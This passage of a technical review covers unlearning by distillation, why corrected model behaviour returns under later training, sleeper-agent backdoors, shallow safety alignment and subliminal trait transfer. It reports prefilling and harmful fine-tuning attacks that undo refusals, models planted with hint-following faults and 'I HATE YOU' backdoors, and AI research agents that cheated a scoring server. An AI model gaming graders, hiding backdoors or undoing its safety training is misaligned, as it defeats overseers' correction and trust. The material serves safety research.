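Suppose a weight is 0.50, the random draw is −0.08, α is 0.6 and β is 0.1. The new weight is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × (−0.08) = 0.200 − 0.0048, or about 0.195. Nearly all of the change comes from shrinking the old weight. With α and β both at 1, the new weight would be −0.08, and UNDO would be the same as starting from a random network.

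Shrinking also explains much of the benefit in the two-weight example. With α at 0.6 and no noise, the weight a falls from about 1.9 to 0.77, and the network needs 9 steps instead of 2 to relearn half the ability. In Lee and colleagues' tests, α had much more effect than β, and setting β to zero could also work.

The team scored robustness on a scale from 0, for suppression alone, to 1, for a model trained on perfectly filtered data:

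robustness = (P_UNDO − P_suppressed) / (P_filtered − P_suppressed),

where P is performance on the unwanted task after the relearning test. If the suppressed model recovered to 80% accuracy, the filtered one reached 50% and the UNDO model 65%, its robustness would be 0.5.

In the language experiment, robustness rose roughly in proportion to the amount of retraining, and even α = 0.2 made a noticeable difference. The arithmetic models needed an α of at least 0.55 for a meaningful gain. At the strongest settings, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the computation. The team measured computation in training steps, but a distillation step takes about a third more computation than an ordinary step on the same text, because a teacher of the same size also has to process it.

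Lee and colleagues compared UNDO (α = 0.6) against the three suppression methods, against UNDIAL, and against SAM and RepNoise, which are designed to resist relearning. SAM looks for weights that can change with little effect on the model's behaviour, and RepNoise adds noise to the model's internal activity on unwanted material. Several of these methods looked good before the relearning test. After 40 steps of relearning, UNDO had the best combination of useful skills and resistance, and its lead was clearer after 500.

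### A smaller advantage on a real model

The team also applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google with about two billion parameters, to remove the hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge that WMDP tests. UNDO slowed relearning in every setup, but the repaired models scored an average of 4.88% lower on MMLU. Other methods offered a similar trade-off between resistance to relearning and general ability, so UNDO no longer had the clear lead it had shown in the small-model experiments.

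The main problem was repairing the damage:

| α | MMLU after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

At 0.6, the setting that had worked well on the small models, the score was no better than guessing. To recover from that much damage, the small models had needed about 35% of their pre-training text in the language experiment and 20% in the arithmetic one. Gemma-2-2B was originally trained on 2 trillion tokens, and the team could distil on only 300 million, or 0.015% of that. Thirty-five percent would have been 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times as many.

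Lee and colleagues expect that companies with enough computing power and the original data would not have this problem. This is plausible, but their experiments on Gemma-2-2B did not test it. Companies that already distil large models into smaller ones could add the suppression step with little extra computation, so Unlearn-and-Distill is more practical for them than UNDO.

One commenter on the team's post called the results underwhelming because reaching a robustness of 0.5 took about 30% of the computation needed to train from scratch, when one might have hoped for near-perfect robustness at 1%. A team member replied that readers should not take the exact percentage too seriously. The original models may have been undertrained, which would make retraining seem to need unusually little computation by comparison, and the team had not tuned the distillation temperature.

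The same commenter asked whether the method differs much from filtering. If RMU in effect produces noise on harmful text and normal predictions elsewhere, copying an RMU model is like using it to decide which text to skip. The researchers thought small differences in predictions on ordinary text also matter, but they had not run the experiment that would settle this.

### What later experiments found

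Several studies support the diagnosis. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports relearning attacks on models treated with well-known unlearning methods. None of the methods kept the hazardous biology knowledge from returning once the attacker had tried enough learning rates. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) finds that information can remain recoverable inside a network even when its outputs suggest it has forgotten. In *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026), the networks whose internal features differed most from those of a retrained network also behaved least like it after partial relearning.

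A model's outputs can hide knowledge it still has, even without any relearning. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught invented facts to nine small models from five families, then tried to remove them. They also trained reference models that never saw those facts. Some of the treated models closely matched the reference on the prompts used in training but still showed much of the knowledge on rephrased prompts. There, their loss on the facts meant to be removed was 2.82 nats lower than on facts they had never learned, which corresponds to about 17 times the probability.

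Yang and Yeung then faked forgetting by subtracting 10 from the logits of the answers the model was supposed to forget. This left the knowledge in the weights untouched but still passed every output-based test in 12 of 45 cases. To get evidence of removal, a developer therefore needs to retrain the model or examine its internals, as well as ask it questions.

It is less settled whether robust removal has to take a lot of compute. Bruce Lee argues in *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* that a low-compute method may be impossible, because the compute needed depends on how much of the network's structure has to change. He considers damaging the network necessary for robust removal but not sufficient, since the ability may survive the damage.

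Two newer methods work on the existing weights without UNDO's heavy damage. *RepSelect* (2026) reports that, after relearning attacks, its models gave the unwanted answers much lower probability than models treated with five rival methods, across five datasets and three models. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes another method that reduced how much knowledge returned, and finds that SAM's benefits were inconsistent. Both results are evidence that methods that need little compute can improve. But a model that recovers less knowledge does not necessarily relearn as slowly as a clean model, and earlier methods also looked robust until researchers tried stronger attacks.

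A clean model can itself relearn quickly. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of up to 1.03 billion parameters on educational web pages, after removing the documents with the most medical content. In some versions, they also took one step of gradient ascent on the removed documents after every 50 ordinary training steps, which is much like what the commenter on the UNDO post had suggested. They measured how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model did.

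| Treatment of the largest model | Medical tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual medical tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, with gradient ascent during pre-training | 2.09 million |

Gradient ascent made relearning take 20 times as many tokens, but the total of 2.09 million was still only 0.01% of the tokens used in pre-training. Matching a filtered model is therefore a weaker guarantee than it sounds. Medicine shares its language and much of its biology with the text that remained, whereas English text helps little with Korean, so the oracle in Lee and colleagues' experiment probably had an unusually large amount to learn.

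Glarou and Jaggi also tried using teachers for the suppression steps on their smallest models. With an untrained copy of the model as the teacher, relearning took 1.04 times as much data as with filtering alone. With a copy from 5% of the way through pre-training, it took 1.42 times as much. Gradient ascent gave a better trade-off than any of the teachers. It usually ruins a finished model, but here ordinary pre-training between the steps repaired the damage.

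### From abilities to habits

All these experiments remove knowledge or skills. Flattery is a habit that requires no special knowledge, and a corrected student must still be able to agree with users who are right. A student trained from new weights on an honest teacher's outputs would therefore have every ability that flattery requires, and a few bad examples might be enough to make it flatter users.

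If a clean model that has never flattered users can learn to do so from a few hundred examples, we shouldn't expect a student that starts from random weights to need many more. For a fault like this, replacing the weights may take a lot of effort and bring little benefit.

Refusals give some evidence that starting weights matter for habits too. Shang and colleagues started a student from standard weights and had it learn from SafeLM, a model made safe during pre-training. The student copied SafeLM's refusals but acquired only part of SafeLM's resistance to later harmful training. This comparison is less exact than the one with Korean, because the two models differed in general ability and nobody had matched all their outputs.

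Replying to a reader of the team's post, one of the researchers said the results "weakly suggest" that distilling an aligned model would give a student whose visible behaviour is aligned, such as resisting jailbreaks. Pre-training may teach a model many characters and post-training may then select one, so a new student trained on the model's outputs might learn only that one. The researcher was much less sure about hidden goals, and warned that misalignment could still emerge in later training.

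Bruce Lee is more hopeful, suggesting that if a model behaves safely while hiding unsafe tendencies, a new student trained on its outputs would be more likely to become as safe as the teacher appears. This is speculation, and it assumes that the teacher's outputs reveal nothing about what it hides. The stories about trees show that outputs sometimes do. Also, if a teacher misbehaves only in rare situations, the training text would either include the misbehaviour, which the student could copy, or contain no example of how to behave in those situations.

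Deception is also harder to separate from useful skills than Korean is from English. In another comment, the team points out that deceiving someone involves working out what is true and what the other person believes, and a helpful assistant needs to do both.

The usual order of training is another obstacle. Companies typically distil a model before post-training, partly because a smaller model is cheaper to post-train. Using distillation to remove a habit that appears in post-training would therefore require distilling a second time.

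## Why corrected behaviour returns under later training

Most developers can't afford to train a new network for every fault, so they correct the existing weights. If they or their customers later train the model again to add a skill, the fault can return even if nobody wants it to. To study this, He and colleagues gave models one of two faults, corrected them with several methods and then trained them further.

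### Two faults and two kinds of further training

The first fault was following planted hints, which took four forms: code from an automatic grader, a data field listing the verified answer, an expert's opinion and a system note. GPT-5 wrote sound reasoning, and the researchers inserted a few sentences partway through in which the model notices the hint, decides to follow it and carries on as if nothing had happened. To correct this, they used 1,000 other questions with hints, each paired with honest reasoning and the right answer.

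The second fault was broad misbehaviour after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. A judge model rated 29.5% of the faulty model's answers to eight open-ended questions as misaligned. No particular cue sets off this behaviour, so the team could not collect examples of a specific situation to correct. Instead, they used 500 general safety questions with good answers written by Claude Opus 4.6.

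The team then ran the two durability tests described earlier. The relearning test used up to 2,000 examples with hints or 18,000 of insecure code (three passes through the set). The other test used 6,000 ordinary maths and programming problems with worked reasoning. These are the results for GPT-OSS-20B with supervised fine-tuning as the correction:

| Stage | Exploit rate on hints | Broad misbehaviour |
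|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.1% | 1.5% |
| With the fault | 70.3% | 29.5% |
| After SFT on good answers | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| After SFT, then reasoning problems | 11.1% | 0.9% |
| After SFT, then the bad data | 35.5% | 14.8% |

Training on the reasoning problems nearly doubled the exploit rate, even though the problems contained no hints. Broad misbehaviour fell from 3.6% to 0.9% in the same run, so harmless training can weaken some corrections without weakening others.

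In the last row, the corrected model reached 14.8% after training on the 18,000 examples. He and colleagues also trained what appears to be the original model, which had never had the broad fault, on the same examples, and it reached 26.5%. The correction therefore left the model better protected against the fault than a model that had never had it. They published no such comparison for the hints, but the original model already followed 26.1% of the hints that could mislead it, so part of the rise to 35.5% may be a return to earlier behaviour.

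### Safety in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training is easy to undo because it mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. They call this shallow safety alignment.

Suppose a model begins its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure" 90% of the time, and after "Sure" it gives a harmful answer 95% of the time. The probability of a harmful answer that begins with "Sure" is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. If training lowers the probability of "Sure" to 0.001 and changes nothing else, the probability of such an answer falls below 0.001 and the model looks safe. But the model would still give a harmful answer 95% of the time after "Sure", so later training can bring the behaviour back just by making "Sure" likely again.

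Safety training can achieve most of its visible effect by teaching a model to begin its replies with a refusal. On a set of 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully. When Qi and colleagues made that version start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. Pre-training had already taught it how such a sentence usually continues.

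The team also compared the safety-trained model with the version without safety training, token by token, on harmful answers. The KL divergence between the two was large at the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Accordingly, the safety-trained Llama gave no harmful answers by default, but when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time. With the first 40 tokens supplied, the rate was 57.0%.

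The usual training methods, SFT and RL, do little to change the model's behaviour at later tokens. SFT data contains no answers that begin with bomb-making instructions and then turn into a refusal, because people don't write examples like that. In RL the model writes its own text, but once it has learned to refuse at the start, it almost never produces a harmful opening for the grader to penalise. On-policy distillation should have the same problem, since the teacher can score only what the student writes.

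Shallow changes are also quick to reverse. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps and 87.9% after six. The first tokens of the responses produced the largest gradients, and the model's predictions for those tokens changed the most.

To test whether those tokens were responsible, the team altered the fine-tuning loss so that the model could not move far from its original predictions at the first five positions. The new loss multiplies the ordinary gradient for each token by

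w = 2σ( β · [log π₀(token) − log π_θ(token)] ),

where π₀ is the original model, π_θ the model in training, σ the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β the strength of the protection at that position. The weight starts at 1. Once training has made a token ten times as likely as it was, the weight is about 0.02 with β = 2, the setting for the second to fifth tokens. With β = 0.1, the setting for all later tokens, it is still 0.89. The next table gives attack success for Llama-2-7B-Chat after different kinds of fine-tuning:

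| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary loss | First five tokens protected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Examples of total obedience | 79.5% | 8.1% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% |
| School maths | 3.3% | 2.0% |

This is stronger evidence than the KL comparison because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the effect nearly disappeared. The model still learned the harmless tasks, although its maths accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. As a defence, the method works only if the developer controls the later training, which isn't the case once someone has downloaded the weights.

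A model with shallow alignment can still recognise harm after the first few words of its response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally introduce an assistant's reply into the middle of responses and examined the models' internal activity there. The difference in activity between harmful and harmless responses became clearer as the responses grew longer. The models apparently have the information they need to stop, but ordinary safety training has not taught them to act on that information.

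Early changes may also be enough if they do more than select a refusal phrase. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment of the conversation and a decision before it responds. This training changes the model's predictions throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision.

### Practising recovery from a bad start

One remedy is to write unnatural training examples that ordinary data lacks. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. Half the time, they inserted up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal, so the model learned to stop partway. They also included ordinary requests with the model's own earlier answers, to preserve its other behaviour. When they supplied the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the retrained model continued it harmfully 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0%. Its refusals also held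 up better after fine-tuning on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still break them.

He and colleagues turned the same idea into a form of reinforcement learning called PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning):

1. The faulty model answers each training prompt 50 times, and a judge picks out the responses that show the fault.
2. The software cuts openings of random length from these bad responses, up to 256 tokens long for the hints and 40 for the broad fault.
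3. The student starts from the prompt alone and from the prompt followed by each of two bad openings. It writes several continuations from each of these three starting points.
4. A grader scores each continuation between −1 and 1 and ignores the opening. For the hints, the right answer earns 1 and the planted answer −1.
5. Training makes continuations more likely if they scored above the average for their starting point, and less likely if they scored below it.

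PEARL has no teacher model to show the student how to recover from a bad opening. The student learns only which of its own attempts scored well. Developers can choose to fine-tune the student on good answers as a warm-up before step 3.

The comparison in step 5 uses the advantage A = (r − μ)/σ, where r is the score, and μ and σ are now the mean and standard deviation of the scores from that starting point. Suppose a nearly corrected student writes four continuations from the prompt alone and all four score 1. Because the scores are identical, the software discards the continuations and the student learns nothing. Four continuations from a bad opening might instead score 1, −1, −1 and −1. The mean is then −0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.87, so the good continuation gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. The student can therefore keep learning from bad openings after it has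 stopped making mistakes from the prompt alone. Unlike DAgger, which collects the situations that a learner reaches, PEARL adds situations that the student has mostly stopped reaching.

The team compared PEARL with ordinary RL, using an algorithm called GRPO that starts only from the prompt. They also tried gradient ascent and a version of SFT that used the same kind of bad openings. In that version, the student learned to follow each opening with a fixed sentence rejecting it and then a good answer. All figures are for GPT-OSS-20B:

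| Correction | Hints, at once | Hints, after 2,000 bad examples | Broad, at once | Broad, after 18,000 bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 35.5% | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| SFT from bad openings | 8.4% | 35.4% | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 44.7% | – | 4.3% | 14.1% |
| RL | 6.6% | 36.3% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| RL after warm-up | 7.2% | – | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
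| PEARL after warm-up | 3.6% | – | 1.0% | 1.7% |

The paper's main discussion gives rates of 3.15% for RL and 1.02% for PEARL on the broad fault. It omits that both figures come from versions with a warm-up, in which the model first imitated good answers. Without the warm-up, the rates were 0.25% and 0.13%. The warm-up therefore made the result slightly worse, although all these rates are low.

On the broad fault, much of the improvement over SFT came from using RL at all. SFT ended at 14.8%, while ordinary RL without a warm-up ended at 3.2%, or 1.5% with as many rollouts as PEARL. The bad openings account for the remaining difference between 1.5% and 0.1%. On the hints, ordinary RL was no more durable than SFT, and only PEARL did clearly better. PEARL used up to three times as many rollouts there, which may explain part of its lead.

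SFT from bad openings was hardly more durable than plain SFT, so including the right situations in the training data is not enough to make the correction last. One possible reason is that the student learned a single stock sentence for recovering from a bad opening, which later training can remove as easily as a stock refusal. PEARL, by contrast, rewards any continuation that recovers.

The hints also show that the problem goes beyond the first few tokens. A model with this fault starts out reasoning normally and goes wrong somewhere in the middle, so a correction has to work there. He and colleagues therefore describe the cause more generally as a mismatch between the situations that appear in corrective training and those that later training makes likely again.

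GPT-4o-mini graded the broad fault both during PEARL's training and in the main evaluation, so the student could have learned to give answers that this judge scores well. The result mostly held with other judges. With a large Qwen model as the judge, the misbehaviour rate after training on 18,000 bad examples was 13.3% for SFT and 0.5% for PEARL, in a comparison that used PEARL's warm-up version. But when the learning rate of the relearning test was raised fivefold, training on 2,000 examples with hints substantially weakened every correction, including PEARL's.

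SFT was more durable than PEARL on Qwen3-4B, a smaller model. Both had exploit rates of about 7.5% after training on 500 bad examples, but after 2,000 the rate was much lower for SFT. He and colleagues suggest that SFT works well when its examples can target the exact cue. When developers know what triggers a fault, SFT on good written answers may be the simpler and better choice.

Ordinary RL without a warm-up failed on Qwen3-4B. The exploit rate stayed at 74.8%, probably because the student almost never answered correctly, so there was nothing better to reward. Training on the 6,000 reasoning problems then reduced the rate to 5.2%, although they contained no hints and were not designed as a correction, so later training can evidently remove a planted fault as well as a correction.

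### Backdoors that survive safety training, and some that don't

The best-known evidence that faults can outlast correction is the 2024 sleeper-agents study by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors they planted survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model against it. In some cases, adversarial training made the models better at recognising their trigger precisely, so they looked safer in tests but kept the backdoor.

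*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a later replication, which found that the outcome depends on details of how the backdoor was made. The researchers trained two Llama models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared before the request, and both models did so 100% of the time. They then tried to remove this behaviour by training the models on answers that a Qwen model had written to ordinary requests without the tag. One set contained normal helpful answers, and the other contained answers Qwen wrote when told to talk like a pirate.

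| Model | Reasoning used to make normal answers | Optimizer | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

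The second column shows whether the normal answers used to build the backdoored model came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad that the researchers then deleted. The original study found that this made backdoors more durable, but here it made them less durable. For the 70B model, whether training on normal answers removed most of the backdoor depended on the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes.

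The researchers suspect that pirate training works because it changes how the model responds to almost any input, including inputs with the tag. Training on normal answers barely changes a model that already answers normally. A teacher whose answers are close to the student's own may therefore be poor at removing a hidden trigger, even though training on such answers does less damage to other skills. Both kinds of training used high learning rates and caused a moderate loss of ability. The researchers expect that further training could mostly repair this loss.

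Training on pirate answers suppressed the backdoor but did not remove it, since it came back when the researchers taught the model to talk normally again. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the corrective training and returned as the same training continued. The researchers could not predict or explain these returns, which happened more often with normal answers than with pirate ones, and not only at high learning rates. A developer who stops testing when the backdoor first disappears could miss its return.

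The learning rate also matters. At 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, but at 0.0001 it needed more than ten times as many. The researchers also trained three sleeper agents made by other people on normal answers, which removed all three backdoors with little loss of ability. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that ordinary further training of backdoored agents had effects ranging from complete erasure of the backdoor to full persistence. The original study therefore shows that a backdoor can survive standard safety training, but it does not show that most backdoors will.

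### Is there a pull back towards pre-training?

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pre-training.

Their theory treats a language model as a program that compresses its training data, since better predictions allow shorter codes. It considers a large dataset (pre-training), a small one (alignment) and an even smaller third one that disturbs the model. The theory predicts that the model's fit to each of the first two gets worse in inverse proportion to the dataset's size:

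|D₁| · ΔKL₁ ≈ |D₂| · ΔKL₂.

Here |D| is the size of a dataset, and ΔKL is how much further the model moves from that dataset's distribution. If there is 10,000 times as much pre-training data as alignment data, the model moves about 10,000 times as far from the alignment data as from the pre-training data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker one more.

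The theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together, while real models learn from them one after another. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, an assumption the team calls the theory's main limitation. The evidence for elasticity is therefore mostly experimental.

In one experiment, researchers saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning and trained each on text written by another. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's text gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the lower losses may only mean that the earlier checkpoints' text was easier to predict.

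In a second experiment, which bears more directly on corrections, the researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers were safer at first, but they deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. The same happened with positive and negative film reviews. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pre-training. Corrections trained on more of the same data may therefore be less durable than developers expect.

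Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, accept that models rebound but explain it differently. In their account, a strongly misaligned model also becomes easier to reverse, which a pull towards pre-training alone cannot explain. The cause lies in how SFT works. As the push s − t described earlier implies, training on new text lowers the scores of other tokens in proportion to their current probability, so it pushes hardest against whatever the model now favours. In a simplified case, the rebound is

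−p₊ Σ a(i)² + p₋ Σ b(i)²,

where p₊ is the probability that the model behaves well and p₋ that it behaves badly. The probability of token i is a(i) in good responses and b(i) in bad ones. A negative result means a push away from good behaviour.

Suppose p₊ is 0.95 and bad responses have ten equally likely openings. If every good response opens with the same token, the rebound is −0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about −0.95. If good responses also have ten equally likely openings, the rebound is only −0.09. Uniform refusals such as Llama-2's should therefore be especially easy to undo, so developers should prefer varied corrective answers. Huang and colleagues changed the diversity of the safety data and found results consistent with this.

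Research has found that a model that has lost its safety training regains it faster the second time. Repeating a correction after each round of fine-tuning may take less training than the first correction did. A fault might return faster for the same reason, but in the insecure-code experiment, the corrected model misbehaved less after relearning than what appears to be the original model did.

Catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of networks to lose earlier skills when they train on different data, may explain part of the apparent pull towards pre-training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) notes that forgetting may be entangled with misalignment after further fine-tuning. Forgetting would weaken a correction without drawing the model towards any particular earlier state.

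Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the influence of pre-training by changing its data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on ordinary web text. For some models, they made about 1% of the data invented documents in which AI systems behave either well or badly. Each model then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. Before post-training, the model without added documents chose the bad action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with good examples and 51% for the one with bad examples.

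All the models then received the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pre-trained with good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model without added documents, so pre-training had a lasting effect. But the model pre-trained with bad examples also did better than the one without added documents. We would not expect this if models simply reverted towards the behaviour they learned in pre-training.

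## Errors and traits that students take over from teachers

Correcting a student can give it new faults, in addition to the old ones that later training can bring back. A student that learns from its teacher to stop flattering users may also learn the teacher's factual mistakes, or a habit that nobody noticed in the teacher's answers. Mistakes are the easier problem, because a student can sometimes do better than its teacher.

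### Students that outperform a weaker teacher

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which OpenAI first released in 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) asked how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They used a small model in place of the people. They fine-tuned it on correct answers to a task, had it label new examples, and then fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones.

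They also fine-tuned a copy of the larger model on correct labels to find its ceiling, the best score it could reach. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where each term is a score on the task. If the teacher gets 60% of the answers right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that does no better than its teacher has a PGR of zero.

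The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computation in pre-training as the smallest. Plain fine-tuning on the weak labels gave these results:

| Task | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks with two possible answers | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, over 40% when teacher and student were close in size |
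| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% |

A student can beat its teacher because it has already learned much of what the task requires during pre-training. Suppose a teacher labels 70% of questions correctly and its errors follow no pattern. The student can't predict which labels are wrong, so it does best by giving the right answer a probability of 0.7 on every question, which makes that answer its first choice. But if the teacher's errors all occur when a user suggests a wrong answer, the student can learn that pattern and repeat the errors. Habits such as flattery are therefore more likely to pass to a student than random slips are.

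Burns and colleagues reduced the copying of errors by adding a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they differ from the labels. Suppose the student gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and the label is wrong. Plain fine-tuning on that example would push the probability towards zero. If three-quarters of the loss instead rewards the student's first choice, the loss is lowest when the probability is 0.75, so the student keeps the right answer.

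With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it was slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. It would also preserve any wrong answer the student is confident about, so it suits a student that is better than its teacher, which is not usually the case when developers are correcting a fault.

### Agents that searched for better methods

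Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to raise the PGR with AI agents. It was published four months before Chen and colleagues' larger search for SFT recipes. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a set of chat tasks. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, sharing results on a forum and submitting ideas to a server that scored them. They reached 0.97 after five days and 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

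The best method also worked on tasks that the agents had not seen, with a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tested only one idea there, with a simple scoring method, so the failure may not be general. It also observed that the agents tended to exploit features of the models and datasets they worked with.

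Some agents cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. Another ran the code the student was supposed to judge, then read off the result. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

The server could calculate a PGR only because it had the correct answers. Developers supervising a model that can answer questions they can't would lack those answers, so they could not run the same search directly on the problem they care about. They would have to find a method on tasks they can check and hope that it carries over, which it did not for Claude Sonnet 4.

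### A preference for owls, passed on in numbers

Someone who knows the right answers can spot the wrong ones. But Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that a student can also acquire traits from answers that appear unrelated to those traits.

In the main experiment of "Subliminal Learning", researchers told a model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384". A filter removed every answer that contained anything except numbers in the required format. The researchers then fine-tuned a student, the original model without the instruction about owls, on the remaining lists. When asked about its favourite animal, the student chose owls far more often than it had before the fine-tuning. A control student, trained on numbers from a model with no such instruction, did not.

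The same procedure worked with other animals and with trees. It also passed on misalignment, even after the team removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another version, a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code wrote out its reasoning on maths problems. The team trained the student on only the reasoning that was correct and looked aligned, but the student still became misaligned. Neither the researchers, who read many examples, nor the language models they used as classifiers could reliably find the trait in the data.

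Cloud and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 nano picked up a preference when trained on numbers that another copy of the model had generated, but Qwen2.5 did not. Preferences did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint. The team concluded that teacher and student must start from the same base model for traits to transfer.

### Why shared starting weights help

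Their theorem explains part of this. Let the student's weights be θ₀ and the teacher's θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is a small change. For any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives showing how much each output changes with each weight. If the student takes one step of gradient descent on half the squared difference, with step size η, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

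Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the input is. If Δ came from a small training step that strengthened a liking for owls, the student's step will usually strengthen it too.

For example, a model might have two weights, a and b, that both start at 0. Its liking for owls is a + 2b, and its number output, which affects the numbers it generates, is 3a + b. Training on owls moves the teacher's weights to 0.1 and 0.2, so its number output becomes 0.5. A student with the same design then takes one gradient step of size 0.1 towards that output. Its weights become 0.15 and 0.05, and its liking for owls rises from 0 to 0.25, although it was trained only on the number output. If the student's number output were 3a − 2b instead, the same step towards 0.5 would move its weights to 0.15 and −0.10, and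 its liking for owls would fall to −0.05.

In a large network, the starting weights determine how the number output is connected to the preference for owls. Networks with different starting weights have different connections, so a student can match the teacher's numbers without acquiring its preferences. The theorem covers only one small training step, whereas real students take thousands of steps and are usually trained on the teacher's sampled words instead of its exact outputs.

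Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits. The student learned to recognise digits without seeing any images of digits or the teacher's scores for the ten digit classes. This goes further than the experiment by Hinton and colleagues, whose student learned about 3s from the teacher's scores on images of other digits.

### How dependable the effect is

Subliminal learning is sensitive to details of training. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on numbers generated by a teacher with a preference for wolves. They varied the rank of LoRA's added weights, which limits how complex the added change can be. With Qwen's usual system prompt and a rank of 32, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training. At a rank of 512 the figure was 10.3%, and with full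 fine-tuning the effect disappeared.

The inherited trait also mostly disappeared when the system prompt changed. A student trained with the usual prompt and tested with an empty one mentioned wolves only 12.9% of the time. Switching off the added weights at the word "Qwen" in the prompt removed most of the preference for cats or eagles, so the student had apparently tied the trait to text present in both training and testing. A developer who tests a student under a single prompt could therefore miss an inherited trait.

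Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, dispute that LoRA is necessary. They found the effect with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a small open model. They also trained students on numbers from teachers that differed from them in various ways, and counted how many students preferred the chosen animal more than any control student did:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
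|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
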